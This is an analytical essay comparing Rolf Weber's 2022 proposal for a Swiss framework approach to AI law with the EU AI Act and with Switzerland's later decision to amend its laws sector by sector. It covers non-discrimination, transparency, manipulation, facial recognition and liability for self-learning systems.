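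The code gave Weber much of what he had asked for, but also shows how hard it is to make co-regulation legitimate. A 2025 post on the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog argued that the code would shape how the Commission enforced the Act, even though companies could in theory prove compliance in other ways. Yet the Act set hardly any rules for drafting the code. Inviting 1,000 stakeholders to comment does not answer the first two of Weber's four questions, which are who may write the rules and in whose interest.

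The high-risk duties, which Weber had found too dense, have not yet taken effect. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force a few days earlier and postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay lends some support to his warning that such detailed rules would be hard to apply. But the Commission proposed it partly because private standards organisations were late with the technical standards, whereas Weber had expected private rule-making to be faster than legislation.

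## His proposal for Swiss AI law and what Switzerland chose

While the EU was drafting its AI Act, the Swiss government had no plans for its own AI legislation. A federal working group had concluded in December 2019 that existing law was largely sufficient for AI. The Federal Council adopted guidelines for AI in its own administration in November 2020 and decided in August 2021 to set up an AI competence network. In January 2022, Weber argued in his EuZ article *Künstliche Intelligenz: Regulatorische Überlegungen zum "Wie" und "Was"* that Switzerland needed new rules but should not copy those of the EU.

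### A framework law on the model of the DLT Act

Weber begins by comparing the EU's horizontal approach with vertical regulation, which has separate rules for each sector. Horizontal rules avoid fragmenting the law, but they can't easily account for differences between industries. Health care, he says, does not necessarily need the same rules as car making. He also cites Swiss financial law, where the authorities had meant to replace separate statutes with horizontal ones. They partly did so, but banks, insurers and investment funds kept their own statutes.

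He therefore proposed a technology-neutral framework law modelled on the DLT Act, on which he had advised the government. In 2019 the Federal Council wanted to attract blockchain companies but decided against a comprehensive blockchain code like Liechtenstein's. Officials proposed changes only where existing law obstructed blockchain transactions or failed to cover them. One amendment to the Code of Obligations created a new kind of security that exists only as an entry in a shared electronic register. Another, to the bankruptcy statute, lets customers recover their crypto-assets if the company storing them fails. The DLT Act, which Parliament passed unanimously, consists almost entirely of such amendments.

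Weber and the lawyer Hans Kuhn then edited a book on the new law, *Entwicklungen im Schweizer Blockchain-Recht* ("Developments in Swiss blockchain law", 2021). In the 2022 article he cites their introduction to support the view that a framework law suits complex subjects, so he is relying partly on his own earlier work.

For AI, he suggested a "federal act on the adaptation of federal law to developments in artificial intelligence", a title that echoes the official name of the DLT Act. But he thought amendments would not be enough, and that parliament might have to write new statutes on some subjects, such as non-discrimination and IT security.

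The term "framework law" is slightly confusing here. It usually means a statute that lays down principles for later rules to fill in, but Weber also uses it for the DLT Act, which is a package of amendments. He likens his model to the framework convention then under discussion at the Council of Europe as well, which would set principles. The difference matters for co-regulation, which he wanted the Swiss law to encourage, because an industry code can only give detail to a general duty if a statute states that duty first. Weber says his law could contain both general and specific rules, but he doesn't draft any.

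### Equivalent to EU rules, not identical

Switzerland could not ignore the EU's plans, because the proposal applied to companies anywhere in the world if people used their AI systems, or the output of those systems, inside the EU. Müller, whose article on the proposal appeared in the same issue as Weber's, gave the example of a chatbot on a Swiss government website that Swiss citizens living in the EU consult. She expected many companies that serve both markets to build all their systems to the EU standard, because separate versions would cost too much.

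Weber concluded that Swiss rules should reach a comparable standard so that Swiss products would not lose access to the EU market. But equivalent rules need not be identical. He points out that the Swiss data protection statute requires foreign countries to protect personal data adequately, but not to follow the same principles. He also warned against giving up the competitive advantage of lighter rules too quickly, since Swiss companies can sell AI worldwide.

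In data protection, one side can formally decide that the other's law is good enough, and personal data may then cross the border. The EU's AI proposal offered no comparable decision, so a Swiss company selling a high-risk system in Germany would have to meet the EU's requirements, however good Swiss law was. Lighter Swiss rules would therefore mainly help companies that sell in Switzerland or outside Europe.

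Braun Binder and colleagues had described this option openly in June 2021. They wrote that Switzerland could leave companies to decide whether and when to follow EU law, and present itself as a place to experiment with AI. They also suggested that the EU's requirements might be a trade barrier that breached WTO law. Weber left that point for separate study, despite his background in trade disputes.

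### Non-discrimination: the exception to his rule

Weber divided the subject into non-discrimination, transparency, manipulation, data protection and security, and liability, much as Braun Binder and colleagues had done. He discussed each topic briefly because their work had already covered the details.

He calls non-discrimination probably the most central challenge. The Swiss constitution protects people against discrimination by public authorities, but only scattered rules apply between private parties, such as those on equality between women and men. Braun Binder and colleagues illustrate the problem with an American sex worker whom Airbnb barred from its platform after she booked a flat for a private trip with her partner. The company was using AI to judge users' trustworthiness from public information about them online, even when it had nothing to do with how they used Airbnb.

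They would prefer Swiss courts to treat such discrimination as a violation of personality under Article 28 of the Civil Code, the general protection for a person's dignity, privacy and reputation. This would require no new statute. The article covers only interference of a certain severity, which would exclude trivial cases, and a company could still defend itself by showing an objective reason for treating someone differently. They call this an "organic" development of existing law and would consider a general ban on discrimination only if this approach proved insufficient.

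Weber doubted that it would be enough. He wanted a general statute that covered public authorities and, more than current law does, private companies. He usually prefers sector rules, but he reasoned that parliament could hardly amend every statute under which discrimination might occur.

Weber's argument is stronger, partly because Braun Binder and colleagues themselves acknowledge that indirect discrimination has always been hard to prove and that AI makes it harder. A rejected applicant rarely knows how a system treated everyone else, so few people would sue, and courts can develop the law only through the cases that reach them. An Austrian dispute that Braun Binder and colleagues describe also supports Weber's argument. The public employment service's algorithm for predicting jobseekers' chances gave lower scores to women and people with disabilities. The data protection authority stopped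 it in August 2020 and a court lifted the ban that December, but the litigation was mainly about whether the service had a legal basis for processing the data, rather than about discrimination.

Weber doesn't say whether his proposed statute would ease the burden of proof or allow associations to sue on behalf of the people affected.

### Transparency, manipulation and data

On transparency, Weber wanted explanations to suit the person receiving them and the importance of the decision. This could work as in the medical example from Braun Binder and colleagues, where a doctor has to know enough about a diagnostic system to judge when to trust it, while most patients need only know that AI contributed to the diagnosis. Weber also considered a duty to label the use of AI and a public register of the systems that authorities use. He accepted that companies' interest in keeping their methods secret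 has to be weighed in each case, and that the police can't publish their crime forecasts in advance without defeating the purpose.

He was less concerned about manipulation, such as the covert influence of recommendation algorithms on social media. Weber considered Switzerland's existing rules on defamation, unfair competition and serious disinformation before referendums flexible enough. He saw no reason to adopt the EU's proposed ban on manipulative AI, which he found too vague. At most, he thought, parliament might define manipulation more precisely in the unfair competition statute.

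This claim is stronger than the evidence supports. Most of the rules he cites deal with false or misleading statements, but a system can exploit a person's habits or weaknesses without making false statements. Braun Binder and colleagues, who share his conclusion, acknowledge that the law on this kind of manipulation is only beginning to develop. Swiss courts have hardly considered it.

Weber thought data protection needed only refinements, but that IT security might need its own general statute. This was the second possible exception to his preference for sector rules. He thought private bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) could supply the technical standards, which fits the cooperative approach he favoured elsewhere.

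### Facial recognition and the case for bans

Weber wrote very little about police facial recognition in his article. Braun Binder and colleagues had discussed it at length, using the example of the Welsh police, who scanned crowds at large events such as football matches for people on a watch list. If a Swiss cantonal force did the same, they wrote, it would be unclear which statute allowed it, how accurate the software had to be and whether a match could serve as evidence. They recommended specific rules.

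Müller went further and called for a ban on biometric recognition in public spaces. She regarded the practice as incompatible with fundamental rights because people who know that the authorities can identify and follow them may stop going to demonstrations. She found the EU's proposed ban too narrow because it covered only live identification by the police. Officers could still identify demonstrators afterwards from recorded video, and European companies could still sell the technology abroad.

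Weber mentions facial recognition for mass surveillance only in a footnote, as a candidate for a ban. Under his test, whether to ban a system depends on whether precautions can reduce the danger enough. Müller's objection doesn't obviously fit this test, because it would remain even if the system never made a mistake.

However, the two agreed on the form Swiss legislation should take. Müller observed that AI is used for tasks as different as controlling factory conveyor belts and allocating social benefits, and doubted that a single horizontal law could suit them all. She too preferred to fill the gaps in existing law, with general rules where necessary.

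### Who pays when a self-learning system causes harm

Weber saw the need for legislation most clearly in liability. For example, a cleaning robot in a shopping centre might adapt its routes to what it encounters and, after six months, knock over and injure a customer.

The Swiss Product Liability Act makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, whether or not they were at fault. Its drafters had physical goods in mind. The robot is clearly a product, but if a separate company wrote its control software, the customer can sue that company under the Act only if software counts as a product too. Swiss scholars disagree about whether it does, though Weber notes growing support for including it. Braun Binder and colleagues wanted parliament to state in the Act that software is a product.

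The customer must also show that the robot was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people were entitled to expect when the maker put it on the market. The robot may have worked perfectly at that time. Braun Binder and colleagues argue that a learning machine sold without adequate limits on what it can learn is badly designed, and therefore defective from the start. Weber says only that the concept of a defect needs clarifying.

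He asks who can best control the risk. At first this is the maker, through careful programming, but the maker's control shrinks as the robot learns from use. If the shopping centre trained it improperly, the maker may escape liability. Braun Binder and colleagues would then hold the user responsible, although they concede that injured people often struggle to prove a user's negligence. For self-learning systems, they reject the maker's defence that nobody could have known of the danger at the time of sale, because everyone knows that such systems make mistakes, even if a particular mistake may be unforeseeable.

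Another route is Article 55 of the Code of Obligations, which makes employers liable for harm their staff cause at work unless the employers prove they took due care. In 1984 the Federal Supreme Court applied it strictly to the manufacturer of a defective concrete manhole frame, and it has since served as a second form of product liability. Weber thought courts could apply the article to AI by analogy. This would help injured customers, because the maker would have to prove it took due care. But a maker that tested thoroughly might still escape liability, and no factory test can cover everything a robot will learn later.

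Strict liability would avoid most of these difficulties because the customer would have to prove only that the robot caused the injury. Swiss law already makes the keeper of a car liable regardless of fault and requires the keeper to carry insurance. Weber lists two versions for AI without choosing between them: strict liability in particular sectors, and a general form combined with compulsory insurance. The general version would be hard to reconcile with his wish for technology-neutral law, since the statute would have to define AI to determine who needs insurance.

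The EU has since settled several of these points in its Product Liability Directive of October 2024, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Software now counts as a product, except free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, and makers remain liable for later defects within their control, such as those in updates. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person need only show that a defect is likely.

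The directive matches the view of software that Weber reported with approval, and it emphasises control much as he did. It does not introduce general strict liability for AI or compulsory insurance. Switzerland modelled its Act on the EU's earlier 1985 directive, so the Act will fall behind EU law unless parliament updates it.

### What Switzerland chose

In November 2023 the Federal Council asked its officials to review the options for regulating AI, and they produced several reports. BAKOM, the federal communications office, summarised the options in *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025). The Bundesamt für Justiz, the federal office of justice, found that existing Swiss law applies fully to AI but would need changes if Switzerland ratified the Council of Europe AI Convention.

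The Council of Europe adopted this convention in May 2024. It is a framework treaty, the form Weber had welcomed when the treaty was still only an idea. It requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, through principles such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination. It applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each state must also address the risks from other companies' use of AI, but may choose how.

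On 12 February 2025, the Federal Council decided that Switzerland would ratify the convention and change its laws sector by sector where possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights. Non-binding measures, such as industry agreements, would supplement the legislation. The business federation economiesuisse welcomed the plan in *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* and quoted the official report's view that Switzerland's technology-neutral law offers a stable foundation. Switzerland signed the convention on 27 March 2025, according to the law firm Wenger Vieli's briefing *Schweizer KI-Regulierung nimmt Form an* (2025).

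Almost two years after the decision, the government has still not published a draft of the legislation. It had wanted one ready for consultation by the end of 2026, but the consultation is now due in spring 2027, as Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) reported on 28 October. The plan has not changed. General rules will cover matters such as data protection, transparency and non-discrimination, and other amendments will be sector-specific. The communications office has also published a guide to help companies and associations write voluntary AI codes. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) describes the binding and voluntary measures as two levels of one policy.

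This broadly resembles Weber's 2022 proposal. Switzerland prefers to amend existing laws and does not plan to copy the EU's AI Act. Like Weber, it makes an exception for non-discrimination. But no source shows that he influenced the decision. Braun Binder and colleagues had recommended targeted, technology-neutral amendments seven months before his article appeared, and Swiss lawmakers were already used to working this way.

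Switzerland's plans do not fully match Weber's proposal. The planned codes are voluntary, which falls short of the co-regulation he wanted. He also wanted a statute on discrimination to cover private companies more fully than current law does, and how far the new rules will do so is still open. The case for working sector by sector is also weakened by BAKOM's survey of sector rules, which found similar problems everywhere, chiefly opaque decisions, data protection and discrimination, though each sector weighted them differently. If so, Switzerland may need more general rules than either Weber or the Federal Council had in mind.

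A motion in Parliament linked to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 calls for international rules on severe AI risks, a subject outside Weber's five topics. The Federal Council shares some of the motion's aims but opposes it, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).
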